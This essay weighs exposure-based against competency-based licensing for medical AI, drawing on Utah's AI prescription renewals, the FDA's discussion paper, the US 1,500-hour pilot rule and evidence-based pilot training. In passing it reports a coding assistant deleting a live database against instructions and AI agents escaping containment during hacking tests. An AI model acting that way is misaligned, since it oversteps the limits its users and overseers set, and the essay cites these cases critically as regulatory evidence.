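# Accumulated exposure or demonstrated competency as grounds for licensing AI

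## What a licence can ask for

A licence is permission from a public authority to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. Governments license doctors and pilots because patients and passengers cannot easily judge who is competent, and may find out only after they are harmed. Licensing authorities have long relied on evidence of how much of the work a candidate has already done and how the candidate performs under examination. In 2026 two American regulators were weighing the same kinds of evidence for AI systems that do medical work.

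Utah has signed agreements that let software renew prescriptions, with less supervision by doctors as the software handles more cases. Under the agreement with the company Legion, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, a doctor checks the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, and from then on doctors review only a monthly sample. In August the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, took up the idea of examining medical AI by competency, loosely modelled on the way clinicians earn their credentials. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, invites comment on the idea, though the agency stresses that the paper sets no policy. The two approaches overlap. Utah also requires a minimum rate of agreement between doctors and software, and the FDA, as Axios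 reported in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for heavier monitoring afterwards.

### Licence, authorization, competency

*Depoliticizing Healthcare Licensure* (Feldstein and Graboyes, 2021) distinguishes certification from licensing, which people often conflate. Certification attests that someone has reached a level of achievement, while a licence permits an activity. In American medicine, a state licenses a doctor and a private specialty board may later certify her, but she can practise without the board's certificate. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does both at once. A pilot's licence is strictly a certificate, but flying without one is illegal.

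A medical licence also permits more than a pilot's certificate does. A doctor becomes eligible for a licence after medical school, a year of postgraduate training and a state-approved examination. She may then do anything that counts as the normal practice of medicine, including prescribing a drug she has never prescribed before. A pilot may fly only within the limits of the certificate and needs further certification for advanced skills. Feldstein, who has held both credentials, and Graboyes want medicine to copy aviation and want legislators to have less say over who may practise. Their paper is advocacy, but the legal difference it describes does not depend on its political argument.

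For AI, the useful kind of authorization is narrow. It permits a defined kind of work, in a defined setting, with a defined degree of supervision. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, who sees Utah's first prescribing program as "giving something that is not human a medical license". He has a point, since state and federal law had reserved prescribing for licensed professionals. But what Utah granted looks much more like a pilot's certificate in scope. Legion's software may renew certain psychiatric drugs for patients who already take them, but it may not start a drug or change a dose.

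A doctor's licence also identifies a person whom the state can discipline, and the analogy with software is weakest here. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that licensing law has no terms for what a credential asserts when its holder did not produce the substance of the work. The remedies it considers include certifying a particular AI-assisted workflow instead of the whole practitioner, and making whoever signs the output strictly liable for it (answerable for harm even without fault). Evidence about performance, however extensive, does not settle who should answer for a mistake, so a regulator has to decide that separately.

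"Competency", the FDA's word, is more exact than everyday "competence". It means an ability that a role requires, described so that an assessor can judge whether a candidate has shown it. For example, "knows pharmacology" is too vague to assess, but an examiner can score whether a candidate "notices, from a patient's answers, that a newly started drug interacts with the one up for renewal".

Exposure means accumulated hours, cases or miles, without assuming what they show. A volume gate is a rule that loosens supervision after a fixed amount of exposure. Such rules predate AI. Feldstein and Graboyes cite Delaware, where nurse practitioners had to work under supervision for their first 4,000 hours. The same nurse could have practised independently from the start in Arizona, but in California or Florida she would have needed a nominally supervising doctor for her whole career. Thresholds that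 vary this much between states can hardly be based on measurements of how fast nurses learn.

### Hours as training and hours as a test

Exposure can support two different conclusions. The first is that a person has learned from it, and hours that an authority counts on that assumption are time served. The second is that a person or system has come through a trial, whether or not anyone learned anything. Exposure counted this way forms an operating record, which covers what a system did in real use, including its failures and the amount of use.

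Suppose a pilot has flown 1,500 hours, which US rules require of most new airline pilots, and an AI system has been in use for 1,500 hours. The system's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its outputs, have not changed in that time. Each made three serious errors in the first 500 hours and none in the 1,000 hours since.

The natural reading of the pilot's record is that she improved. An examiner can reasonably discount her early errors because she had at most a third of her current experience when she made them. A fixed model is the same system at hour 1,500 as at hour one, so all three errors count against it, and the best simple estimate of its failure rate is three in 1,500 hours, or one in 500. If the underlying rate never changed, the chance of all three errors falling in the first third of the record by luck is one third cubed, or 1 in 27. That is low enough for an examiner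 to check whether something else changed. The later cases may have been easier, or the users may have learned how to phrase their requests. The developer may also have corrected the software after the third error without announcing it, in which case the 1,000 error-free hours belong to a different system from the one that failed.

The same number of hours can also cover a narrower range of conditions for an AI than for a pilot. A pilot needs many months to fly 1,500 hours and meets several kinds of weather in that time. Ten thousand copies of a model can log the same total in nine minutes, all on one afternoon. Copies also don't check one another as colleagues do. If two pilots each miss a certain warning one time in a hundred, and do so independently, both will miss it one time in 10,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which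 agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. Multiplying their individual failure rates would therefore underestimate how often they all fail, and two copies with an identical blind spot could both miss the warning close to one time in a hundred.

Some AI systems can learn from hours of use. A system with fixed weights may still keep notes, stored files or a memory of earlier sessions, and its behaviour can change as these build up. Some newer systems also turn their experience into lasting changes in their weights. Pan and colleagues would treat every such change as a repair that creates a new version, which then has to qualify again. Much more often, the developer learns from the system's use and changes the system. Seven months into Utah's first pilot, with doctors still checking every renewal, Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune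 the system" to approve more requests where reviewers had found it overcautious (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Exposure of this kind improves the next version, but the record it produces belongs to the previous one.

Keeping an operating record also takes more bookkeeping than people usually do. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. They find that exposure, which they would count in miles, task-hours or tool calls, is rarely recorded for AI systems. A product with three reported incidents in 1,500 hours of use is very different from one with three in 1.5 million hours, but nobody can tell them apart without knowing the hours of use.

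The definition of failure can change the result just as much. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count a system as succeeding when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a human. That seems right for medicine. But a regulator who adopts the second rule will also want to know what share of cases the software passes on, because a program that refers nearly everyone to a doctor would otherwise look almost perfect.

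### Ability, reliability and conduct under stress

A regulator wants to know at least three things about a candidate: whether it can do the work, how often it fails in daily work, and how it behaves when something rare and dangerous happens. Examinations mainly test ability and operating records show reliability, but it is hard to learn from either how the candidate will behave in a rare emergency.

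An AI agent can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by giving an agent the same task many times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the agent's consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its overall score is the average over tasks. The score for a task is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of a hundred tasks, while another always succeeds on eighty of them and always fails on the other twenty. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first scores 0.36 for consistency and the second scores 1. A regulator could authorize the second agent for only the eighty tasks it always completes, whereas the first would need supervision on every task.

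Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models on two benchmarks, and found that two years of gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the reason for measuring accuracy and reliability separately still holds.

An operating record may contain no examples of rare stress. A pilot can fly 1,500 hours and never lose an engine. Rabanser and colleagues cite an FAA target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and 1,500 hours is less than two millionths of that. Examiners get round this problem by staging emergencies, such as an engine failure in the first ten minutes of a simulator session. Rabanser and colleagues do something similar to software. They make its tools time out or return errors, then divide its accuracy under those faults by its normal accuracy,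 so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Staged emergencies don't show how often real ones will happen, and they give no information about emergencies that nobody thought to stage.

Each kind of evidence can mislead in a different way. Time served misleads when people put in the hours without learning. Feldstein and Graboyes borrow the phrase "fixed-time/variable-learning" for medical training, in which everyone in a program spends the same number of years but some finish knowing more than others. They describe pilot training as the reverse, because students take as long as they need to reach a fixed standard, though they must still complete a minimum number of hours as well as pass a written examination and a flight test.

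An operating record is misleading when the cases were easy. Fifteen hundred hours of flying in clear daylight over one valley don't show how a pilot would handle ice at night, and a thousand prescription renewals for healthy thirty-year-olds show little about how an AI would handle a renewal for an eighty-year-old on nine drugs.

A test may fail to measure what the job requires. Rabanser and colleagues describe a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Both had looked capable in internal assessments. Those assessments lacked validity, the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion people draw from it.

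### Fitness for a role and dangerous capability

Governments already test AI for another purpose, and the two kinds of testing are easy to confuse. Before developers release frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, government testers look for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction in research. They write that work on machine learning safety has largely studied whether models comply with harmful requests, not the damage a model does when it fails at a legitimate task.

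A high score on a test for dangerous capability counts against the model. Testers try to draw out the most it can do, often with its safeguards switched off, and failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. A test of fitness for a role uses the ordinary product under ordinary conditions, and the candidate passes only if it shows the required ability. The two tests may also examine different things. Tests for dangerous abilities look at the underlying model, whereas the FDA would have the manufacturer evaluate the finished device, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. Because patients don't ask for help designing a pathogen, a spotless record of renewing prescriptions is almost no evidence of whether the underlying model could provide it.

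Conduct is relevant to both inquiries. Pan and colleagues discuss tests of hacking ability in which AI agents got past their containment and affected real systems outside. The agents showed a dangerous skill and also did things nobody had authorized, which would count against them as candidates for any job, including one that involves no hacking.

### What the regulator has to settle

The regulator has to define what it is deciding, starting with the task, before either kind of evidence can support a decision. The FDA's paper sorts functions by what the software does, from supplying information to acting on its own, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much scrutiny each combination would bring. Sorting functions this way is still helpful because it stops a developer from presenting good results in summarising records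 as evidence for prescribing.

The setting matters even when the task stays the same. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that software for patients may need tighter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise an error. A doctor who reads the output helps keep the system safe, so evidence gathered with a doctor reading it may not hold when no doctor does.

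The tolerable rate of failure has to depend on how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measures out of the overall reliability score for this reason, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average. Scale also matters, because a doctor who keeps making a dangerous mistake can harm only the patients she sees, while software that makes the same mistake exposes every patient of every clinic that installs it.

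Perhaps the hardest choice is what to compare the software with. Human clinicians have no strict limit on errors, Digital Health Insights observes, so there is no existing figure to copy. According to Axios, the FDA suggests that many devices might be measured against either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or a median clinician in practice. These standards are very different, because a panel filters out its individual members' slips. A median doctor would presumably disagree with the panel now and then, and software could fall short of it while doing better than half the profession. For some patients, the relevant comparison is instead with having no clinician available. Most counties in Utah have an officially designated shortage of mental health providers, the Utah Department of Commerce reports, and someone there whose prescription has run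 out may be unable to renew it without the software.

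## Flight hours as evidence of a pilot's skill

New American airline pilots need at least 1,500 flight hours, a threshold for accumulated experience that Congress set after a crash in which both pilots had well over that number.

### The Colgan crash and the rule

On the night of February 12, 2009, a turboprop of the regional airline Colgan Air was approaching Buffalo, New York, with ice on its wings. Its speed fell, and neither pilot reacted. The control column then began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to stall (lose lift because air no longer flows smoothly over them). The captain should have lowered the nose, but he pulled back on the column, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, named his response as the probable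 cause. It also listed contributing factors, including the crew's failure to monitor their speed, their chatting during the approach, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icy conditions.

The captain had 3,379 flight hours and the first officer (the second pilot) had 2,244. Colgan had hired him with 618 hours and her with 1,470. A 1,500-hour minimum would have delayed their hiring, hers by only 30 flight hours, but both had more than 1,500 hours long before the crash.

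An editorial against the rule, Aviation Week's *ALPA Misleads On Safety, And It's Hurting US Small Community Service*, concludes from the first officer's total that hours were not a factor. That is too quick, because a total can hide what the hours contained. Of the 1,470 hours she brought to Colgan, only 6 were in conditions, such as cloud, that forced her to fly by instruments. Six minutes before the crash she told the captain that she had never seen icing before she joined the airline. (The editorial also calls fatigue a contributing cause. The NTSB treated it as a safety issue but left it off its list of contributing factors.)

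The captain's test results were more worrying than his hours. He failed four FAA flight tests between 1991 and 2007 and passed each on a later attempt. When he applied to Colgan in 2005, he disclosed one of the three failures he had by then. At a routine check in 2006, the airline graded him unsatisfactory on several items, including "general judgment", and he returned to work after more training.

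Congress responded in August 2010 with a law that raised the requirements for first officers. Airlines had often hired them with as little as 250 hours, according to *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026). From August 2013, first officers needed the airline transport pilot certificate that captains already held. It requires 1,500 hours, including 500 of cross-country flying, 100 at night and 75 on instruments.

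The law allowed the FAA to accept fewer hours from pilots with academic training, if the training would improve safety more than the missing hours would. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) set the minimum at 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates with a bachelor's degree in aviation and 1,250 for those with a two-year aviation degree. A bachelor's degree therefore replaces 500 hours of flying, but the agency had no measurements to support that figure. It had found that aviation degrees contained from 27 to 85 credit hours of relevant courses, so it required 60 for the full reduction. Families of the Colgan victims had wanted the FAA to judge each course separately.

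Other countries require far fewer hours. First officers need around 250 in the European Union and Canada, according to Aviation Week, which adds that no other country has copied the American rule. In 2006, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, introduced a multi-crew pilot licence. It requires 240 hours of training, many of which can be in a simulator. The holder may fly airliners only as a co-pilot, so the licence is narrower than most pilots' certificates and is designed around the job the trainee will do.

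The FAA's own cost-benefit analysis gave little support to the American minimum. The agency estimated that requiring the certificate of first officers would cost $6.4 billion before any academic reductions, and it listed the benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". It also added its own requirements of 30 hours in the classroom, 10 hours in a simulator and a qualification in the particular aircraft. It expected these additions to cost $313 million and bring $577 million in safety benefits. The lack of identifiable benefits from the certificate requirement doesn't prove that the hours are worthless, since investigators can seldom trace a crash to a pilot's lack of another thousand flight hours. Congress had left the agency no choice about the requirement, regardless of what the analysis showed.

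### Four reasons to count hours

The case for a minimum number of flight hours rests on four claims: flying builds skill, long experience exposes pilots to rare dangers, hours are hard to fake, and tests don't measure judgement.

People learn to fly by flying, but how much they learn depends on what they do with the time, and many civilian pilots build up their hours by teaching beginners. The University of North Dakota told the FAA that an average flight instructor would have to log 2,100 total hours before reaching the 500 cross-country hours the certificate requires, presumably because so many lessons stay close to the home airfield. The FAA responded by lowering the cross-country requirement to 200 hours for pilots who use the reduced minimums. The cargo airline Ameriflight also pointed out that the rule requires only 50 hours in aircraft with more than one engine, so a candidate could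 fly the other 1,450 in a single-engine plane.

A pilot can accumulate many hours without meeting rare dangers. The Colgan first officer had done much of her early flying around Phoenix, Arizona, where a pilot can go a long time without meeting ice. She would probably have satisfied today's 75-hour instrument requirement too, because it accepts simulated conditions, in which the pilot typically wears a hood that hides the horizon. She had 86 simulated hours and 6 real ones. Congress had asked for enough hours in difficult conditions, and the FAA met that demand mainly with its new course. This was sensible, since the alternative was to send inexperienced pilots into icing conditions. But the FAA's choice also implies that staged practice prepares pilots for rare dangers better than accumulated flying does. Miguel Marin, ICAO's head of operational safety, made a similar point in *ICAO Meets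 To Discuss Pilot Training Changes* (Niles). He said that unexpected malfunctions catch out crews of automated aircraft, and that preparing for them takes a different kind of training, not simply more hours.

Flight hours can be faked because pilots keep their own logbooks. One aviation company, the IFL Group, warned the FAA that the cost of flying time in larger aircraft would tempt pilots to invent entries. The agency replied that its regulations prohibit falsification. In a flight test, by contrast, an examiner sees the candidate fly. But an hours requirement is harder to meet by cramming. The Colgan captain failed his airline transport test on a Monday and passed it that Thursday, whereas nobody can honestly log several hundred hours in three days. A high minimum therefore screens for persistence, which has some value but is not the same as skill.

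The case for hours is strongest for the remaining skill, judgement, because a flight test lasts only a few hours and people can behave well under observation and carelessly at other times. An instructor who tested the Colgan captain described his decision-making as very good. First officers who had flown with him a month before the crash said he obeyed the rule against unnecessary talk at low altitude, but he broke it on the night of the crash. Yet those first officers had watched him at ordinary work, and the airline's formal check in 2006 had raised doubts about his judgement. A logbook total could not have raised those doubts, because it measures exposure and, unlike an operating record, doesn't show how the pilot handled the flights.

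### How hours relate to performance in training

The fullest evidence on whether hours predict skill comes from four Pilot Source Studies, which compare new airline pilots' backgrounds with their performance in training. *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith et al., 2020) reports the latest and summarises the other three. For it, research teams visited five regional airlines and took pilots' backgrounds from personnel files and their results from training files. The airlines kept no scores, so the main measures were whether pilots completed the course and how many extra sessions or repeated tests they needed.

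| Study | Pilots | Airlines | Flight hours of the pilots who did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,187 | 6 | 501–1,000 |
| 2012 | 4,024 | 7 | 1,001–1,500 |
| 2015 | 6,734 | 19 | 1,500 or fewer |
| 2018 | 9,776 | 5 | 1,500 or fewer |

In 2018, 95.7% of pilots with 750 to 999 hours completed training, as did 94.0% of those with 1,000 to 1,500. Only 89% of all pilots did, so those with more than 1,500 hours must have done noticeably worse. If hours were a good measure of skill, the most experienced recruits should have had the highest completion rate.

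Low-hour recruits tend to be young and recent graduates, and both characteristics were associated with success, so their results do not show that flying makes pilots worse. Among pilots hired within five years of graduating, 94.6% finished the course, compared with half of those hired more than 35 years after graduating. When Smith and colleagues analysed the variables together, age was the strongest predictor of completion, followed by years since graduation and then hours.

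The American rule also limits which low-hour pilots airlines can hire. Under its exemptions, those with 750 to 999 hours must come from the military, and those with 1,000 to 1,499 must have military training or an aviation degree. The low-hour groups in the two later studies should therefore consist almost entirely of people from structured programmes, although some pilots may be in the wrong group because they reported their own hours, sometimes long before they were hired. The success of these groups is good evidence for those programmes, but it gives little idea of how a pilot with 750 hours of casual flying would do.

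Experienced pilots who apply for entry-level jobs at regional airlines may also be a poor sample of experienced pilots in general, because those who are doing well have less reason to apply. An applicant with 5,000 hours may be returning after years away, or may have failed to find work at a larger airline.

The two earlier studies cover pilots hired before the rule, so they avoid its sorting effect, but their results conflict. In the 2010 study, pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours did better than recruits with fewer or more hours. In the 2012 study, the same group needed more extra training. The FAA cited the 2012 result when it refused to lower the minimum below 1,000 hours for university graduates. In a footnote, it also quoted the conclusion of a journal article on the same data that "flight hours are not a good predictor of performance".

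Supporters of the rule can fairly object that finishing a course quickly is different from flying safely. The 2018 study also measured something closer to the job, which was how long new first officers needed supervision on passenger flights. After classroom and simulator training, they fly with a senior captain supervising for at least 25 hours, and some need much longer. Total flight hours did not significantly predict who needed the extra time, but earlier failures in FAA flight tests did. The effect was small: 89% of pilots with no failures finished within the normal range, against 87% of all pilots. Still, the finding is relevant to the Colgan captain, whose total hours gave no indication of his earlier test failures.

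For *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (Todd and Thomas, 2013), trained observers rated crews on 287 short-haul jet flights at an Australian airline. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, there were no statistically significant differences in technical skill between more and less experienced pilots, whether captains or first officers, though there were minor differences in non-technical skills and in the use of automation. However, the airline had already selected and trained all of these pilots, and the flights were normal, so the observers could have missed a difference that appears only in an emergency.

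The sponsors of the 2018 study included the Regional Airline Association, whose members want lower minimums, and two of the airlines that supplied data. The body that organised the study accredits flight degrees, and graduates of those degrees did well in it. These interests don't make the training records false, but the association has overstated what they show. Its report *Mind the Gap* presents the good results of pilots with a "Military ATP (750 hours of flight time)". Smith and colleagues explain that this category records only which minimum a pilot qualified for, and that a former military pilot in it may have had thousands of hours.

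### What accidents can show

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the union that represents most American airline pilots, defends the rule on the grounds that it has saved lives. Perkinson, who writes for the union, counts nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents over the 20 years before the law and says the fatality rate fell by 99.8% between 2010 and 2024.

The fall is real, but very little of it can be credited to flight hours. The count starts in 2010, three years before first officers had to meet the hours requirement. Perkinson also recounts that the same law brought tighter limits on duty time, better record-keeping and training in recovery from loss of control. The FAA's own estimate was much smaller, linking 99 deaths in the ten years to 2010 to accidents that the new standards as a whole, including the added training, could have prevented.

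Fatal airline accidents are also so rare that a single one can change the measured fall in deaths per year. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Counting that collision alone would reduce the fall from 99.8% to roughly 92%, though it would add no evidence about flight hours.

Opponents of the rule point out that in 50 major US airline accidents between 1991 and 2010, only two of the first officers had fewer than 1,500 hours, and investigators blamed pilot performance in neither case. Their statistic has a different fault because it leaves out how much of the flying such pilots did. If they made 4% of the flights, two accidents in 50 is exactly their share, but if they made 1%, it is four times their share.

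### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The unions have not changed their position. ALPA accuses the airlines of trying to cut costs at passengers' expense, and its president, Jason Ambrosi, says that travellers don't deserve "on-the-job training in an airliner". The regional airlines say that the rule makes new pilots spend too long between school and their first airline job, so their skills fade, and that small towns have lost flights because of a pilot shortage. In 2022 Republic Airways, a regional airline, asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy start at 750 hours, the minimum for military pilots. *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the Regional Airline Association supported the request and pilot groups opposed it. The FAA refused the request.

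Both sides have a financial interest in the answer, since a rule that limits the supply of pilots tends to raise their pay. The Colgan first officer had earned $15,800 in the year before the crash. *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that average first-year pay for regional first officers rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024. The supply of pilots recovered over the same period, which suggests that low pay caused part of the shortage. The shortage may not be over. In May 2026, the president of the Regional Airline Association said that hiring by major airlines had again outpaced the supply of new pilots, according to CAPA's *Airline hiring outpaced production of new pilots in US in 1Q2026* (2026).

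For a time the 1,500-hour rule looked vulnerable. President Trump chose Republic's chief executive, Bryan Bedford, to run the FAA. At his confirmation hearing in June 2025, Bedford declined to commit to keeping the minimum, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (2025). By December he was telling senators that he had always supported 1,500 hours combined with structured training. Another regional airline, SkyWest, can now avoid the requirement on some flights. In 2025 it won approval to run scheduled flights with 30-seat jets through a subsidiary that operates under the rules for commuter airlines, which don't impose the same minimum on first officers.

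Congress has kept the 1,500-hour requirement and asked for better training alongside it. In a 2024 law, it directed the FAA to set requirements for an Enhanced Qualification Program, in which airlines would teach a standard national curriculum, including simulator work, to pilots seeking the certificate with fewer hours. The deadline was November 2024. In February 2026, FAA officials told the GAO that they had settled the requirements internally but had no date for issuing them.

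## Competency-based assessment of airline pilots

Regulators decide who may start work as an airline pilot partly by flight hours. To keep working, pilots return to a simulator, usually every six months. Some regulators now let airlines grade them there on general competencies instead of a fixed list of manoeuvres. This method, called evidence-based training, comes from ICAO's *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013), which ICAO replaced with a new edition in April 2026.

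Evidence-based training applies only to the recurrent training of pilots who already hold a licence. It did not abolish the minimum hours required to obtain one, so it is a partial precedent for licensing by competency. Even ICAO's multi-crew licence, which applies similar principles to beginners, requires a minimum number of training hours.

### Why airlines stopped trusting repetition

National rules for recurrent training grew out of the crashes of early jets. According to ICAO, regulators assumed that a pilot who had repeated an event in training was protected against it. As new kinds of accident occurred, regulators added new events, until the required events filled the simulator sessions and training became a "tick box" exercise. A pilot who flew a manoeuvre badly often just flew it again, without anyone working out what had gone wrong.

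Meanwhile aircraft became more reliable, and many accidents now involved no malfunction. In some, the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground, almost always partly because they had lost track of their situation. Practising engine failures does little to prevent such accidents. Crews also had great difficulty with surprises, which are absent from a check that follows the same script every time.

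Because nobody can foresee every accident, ICAO proposes that pilots master a small number of general competencies. It makes the bold assumption that these will carry over to emergencies the pilots have never rehearsed. If that is right, a pilot's performance in a staged emergency can also give some evidence of how they would handle one that nobody thought to stage.

### Choosing what to practise

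A working group of airlines, manufacturers, regulators and pilots' organisations combined several kinds of data, because each has gaps. Flight recorder data, which covered over 3 million flights, can reveal an unstable approach but not why it happened. It also cannot show that a crew flew through its assigned altitude, because it does not include the altitude assigned by air traffic control. Observers in the cockpit can catch such errors, and the group used their reports from about 10,000 ordinary flights. It also analysed more than 3,000 accidents and incidents from the NTSB's records for 1962 to 2010, and three years of results from airlines with advanced training programmes.

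Experienced pilots then rated each threat or error from 1 to 5 on how often a pilot would have to deal with it, how badly it would probably end for an untrained pilot, and how much training would help. The group multiplied the three ratings. An event that a pilot meets at most once in a career (1) scores 25 if it would probably be catastrophic (5) and training is critical (5). A yearly event (4) with minor consequences (2) and a moderate benefit from training (3) scores 24. The group kept items above the median if training made at least a moderate difference, then added others that were especially risky or trainable.

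The resulting programmes differ by generation of aircraft. Pilots of modern jets practise a rejected take-off in every training module, typically twice a year, but an emergency descent only once every three years. ICAO's model programme assumes 48 simulator hours per pilot over three years, so it still includes a planned amount of exposure, but pilots cannot pass just by completing the hours.

### The competencies

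ICAO lists eight competencies and describes them through 72 behaviours that an instructor can look for. The table gives one example for each competency.

| Competency | Example of an observable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Application of procedures | Follows standard procedures unless safety calls for a deviation |
| Communication | Checks that the listener has understood important information |
| Flight path management, automation | Notices when the automation changes mode |
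| Flight path management, manual control | Flies safely using only attitude, speed and thrust |
| Leadership and teamwork | Intervenes confidently when safety requires it |
| Problem solving and decision making | Establishes what has gone wrong and why |
| Situation awareness | Keeps track of time and fuel |
| Workload management | Asks for help early |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a ninth competency, application of knowledge, according to its *Appendix to Opinion No 08/2019 (A)* (2019). The Colgan crew's failure to notice their falling speed would probably come under situation awareness, and the captain's pull on the control column under manual control.

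Some of these behaviours are much easier to observe than others. An instructor can read an aircraft's speed from an instrument, but has to infer from words and actions whether a pilot is anticipating what could happen next. ICAO seems to recognise the difficulty in one case, a pilot's empathy and respect for others, which instructors may discuss in the debriefing but should not record.

### One session, from scenario to grade

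A module begins with the evaluation phase. The crew receive normal flight paperwork and fly a realistic trip in real time, with one or two complications. The instructor plays air traffic control and the cabin crew, and normally doesn't teach or interrupt.

In the manoeuvres phase, the crew practise difficult flying, such as handling an engine failure during take-off. The instructor coaches them and can reset the simulator to repeat the critical few seconds. The scenario phase, the longest, returns to realistic flights and concentrates on the competencies that looked weak in the evaluation. The instructor may stop the flight to teach, or take a pilot's seat and make deliberate mistakes to see whether the other pilot catches them.

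EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) illustrates grading with an example. A crew, busy with other tasks, select the wrong altitude and don't notice. Before the aircraft goes through its assigned altitude, one of them realises that the selected figure makes no sense for the route. They call air traffic control, confirm the correct altitude and fix the mistake.

During the flight the instructor only watches and makes short notes, perhaps "wrong altitude set, no call to check" and "caught it from the route". Afterwards she matches the notes to the listed behaviours. Failing to confirm the altitude when in doubt falls under application of procedures, and later recognising that it didn't fit the route falls under situation awareness. She discusses with the crew why both happened before she gives grades.

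Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), whose rules follow the European model, sets out the recommended scale in the UK CAA's *AMC4 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training*:

| Grade | Outcome | How many behaviours the pilot showed when needed | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe situation | Few or hardly any | Rarely |
| 2 | Not an unsafe situation | Some | Occasionally |
| 3 | Safe situation | Many | Regularly |
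| 4 | Safe situation | Most | Regularly |
| 5 | Enhanced safety, effectiveness and efficiency | All or almost all | Always |

Instructors grade a pilot's performance over the whole phase, with no formula for converting behaviours into a grade. The UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training* warns them against using the behaviours as a checklist. In the altitude example, EASA would accept a 2, 3 or 4 for procedures, depending on the rest of the session, and possibly a 5 for situation awareness. EASA tells instructors to judge, as far as possible, what happened and not what might have happened. This discourages speculation, but it also makes the grade depend partly on luck, since the same lapse can end safely one day and badly the next.

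Suppose the captain gets a 2 for procedures. He is still competent and goes back to flying passengers. If he gets another 2 for procedures in the evaluation six months later, the instructor has to tailor that module's scenario phase to his weakness. If he gets a 2 again in the third module's evaluation and still has a 2 after the tailored training, he needs an extra simulator session within three months, though he may keep flying in the meantime.

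A pilot graded 1 in any competency needs more simulator training and should not fly unsupervised until he reaches at least a 2, however good his other grades are. He should also not fly unsupervised if he receives five or more 2s in a single session. The airline thus tightens or loosens supervision according to the competency he has shown, whereas a volume gate depends only on a count of accumulated exposure.

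### How far instructors agree

Competency-based assessment depends on whether a pilot would get the same grade from a different instructor. In a study for EASA, *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance*, Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues (2024) distinguish agreement among instructors from agreement with an expert standard. Instructors who were all too lenient to the same degree would agree with one another while grading above the standard.

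Ramsdale and colleagues recommend a test that uses a recorded simulator session of about 40 minutes. Five to ten experienced instructors decide the correct grades, and other instructors then watch the recording and grade it anonymously. In the reported results, the experts gave one pilot's communication a 1, but only 50.4% of instructors did the same. Most of the others gave a 2, so 97.3% chose one of the two lowest grades. Ramsdale and colleagues concede that the rate of exact agreement is probably too low, but conclude that the instructors had clearly identified the risk.

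That conclusion is generous, because a 1 stops a pilot from flying unsupervised and a 2 does not. Almost half of the instructors would have let a pilot whom the experts had judged unfit return to passenger flights, unless they failed him on another competency. On procedures, where the experts gave a 2, only 46.4% of instructors matched them and 43.1% gave a 3 or better, which would have triggered no extra training. Agreement was highest on knowledge, where 73.9% matched the experts' grade of 3. Ramsdale and colleagues suggest a target of 95% for the most important judgement, whether the pilot is competent overall.

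Grades from real sessions are more plentiful but harder to interpret, because low ones are so rare. At one airline in the study, fewer than 1% of captains' grades in each competency were a 1 or a 2. Imagine two instructors who each fail one pilot in a hundred, chosen at random. They would agree about 98% of the time without either of them having judged anything. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that EASA suggests, corrects for this:

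κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two random instructors would score zero. EASA sets no minimum score for airlines to reach, and looks instead for improvement over time.

Real sessions can at least show which instructors grade differently from their colleagues. EASA's manual has nicknames for some of them, including "the butcher", who is too strict, and "Santa Claus", who is too lenient. Ramsdale and colleagues describe an instructor who gave a 4 for procedures to about 34% of pilots, compared with about 73% for a typical instructor. He may have been harsh, or he may have had weaker pilots, so they recommend checking what grades other instructors gave the same pilots.

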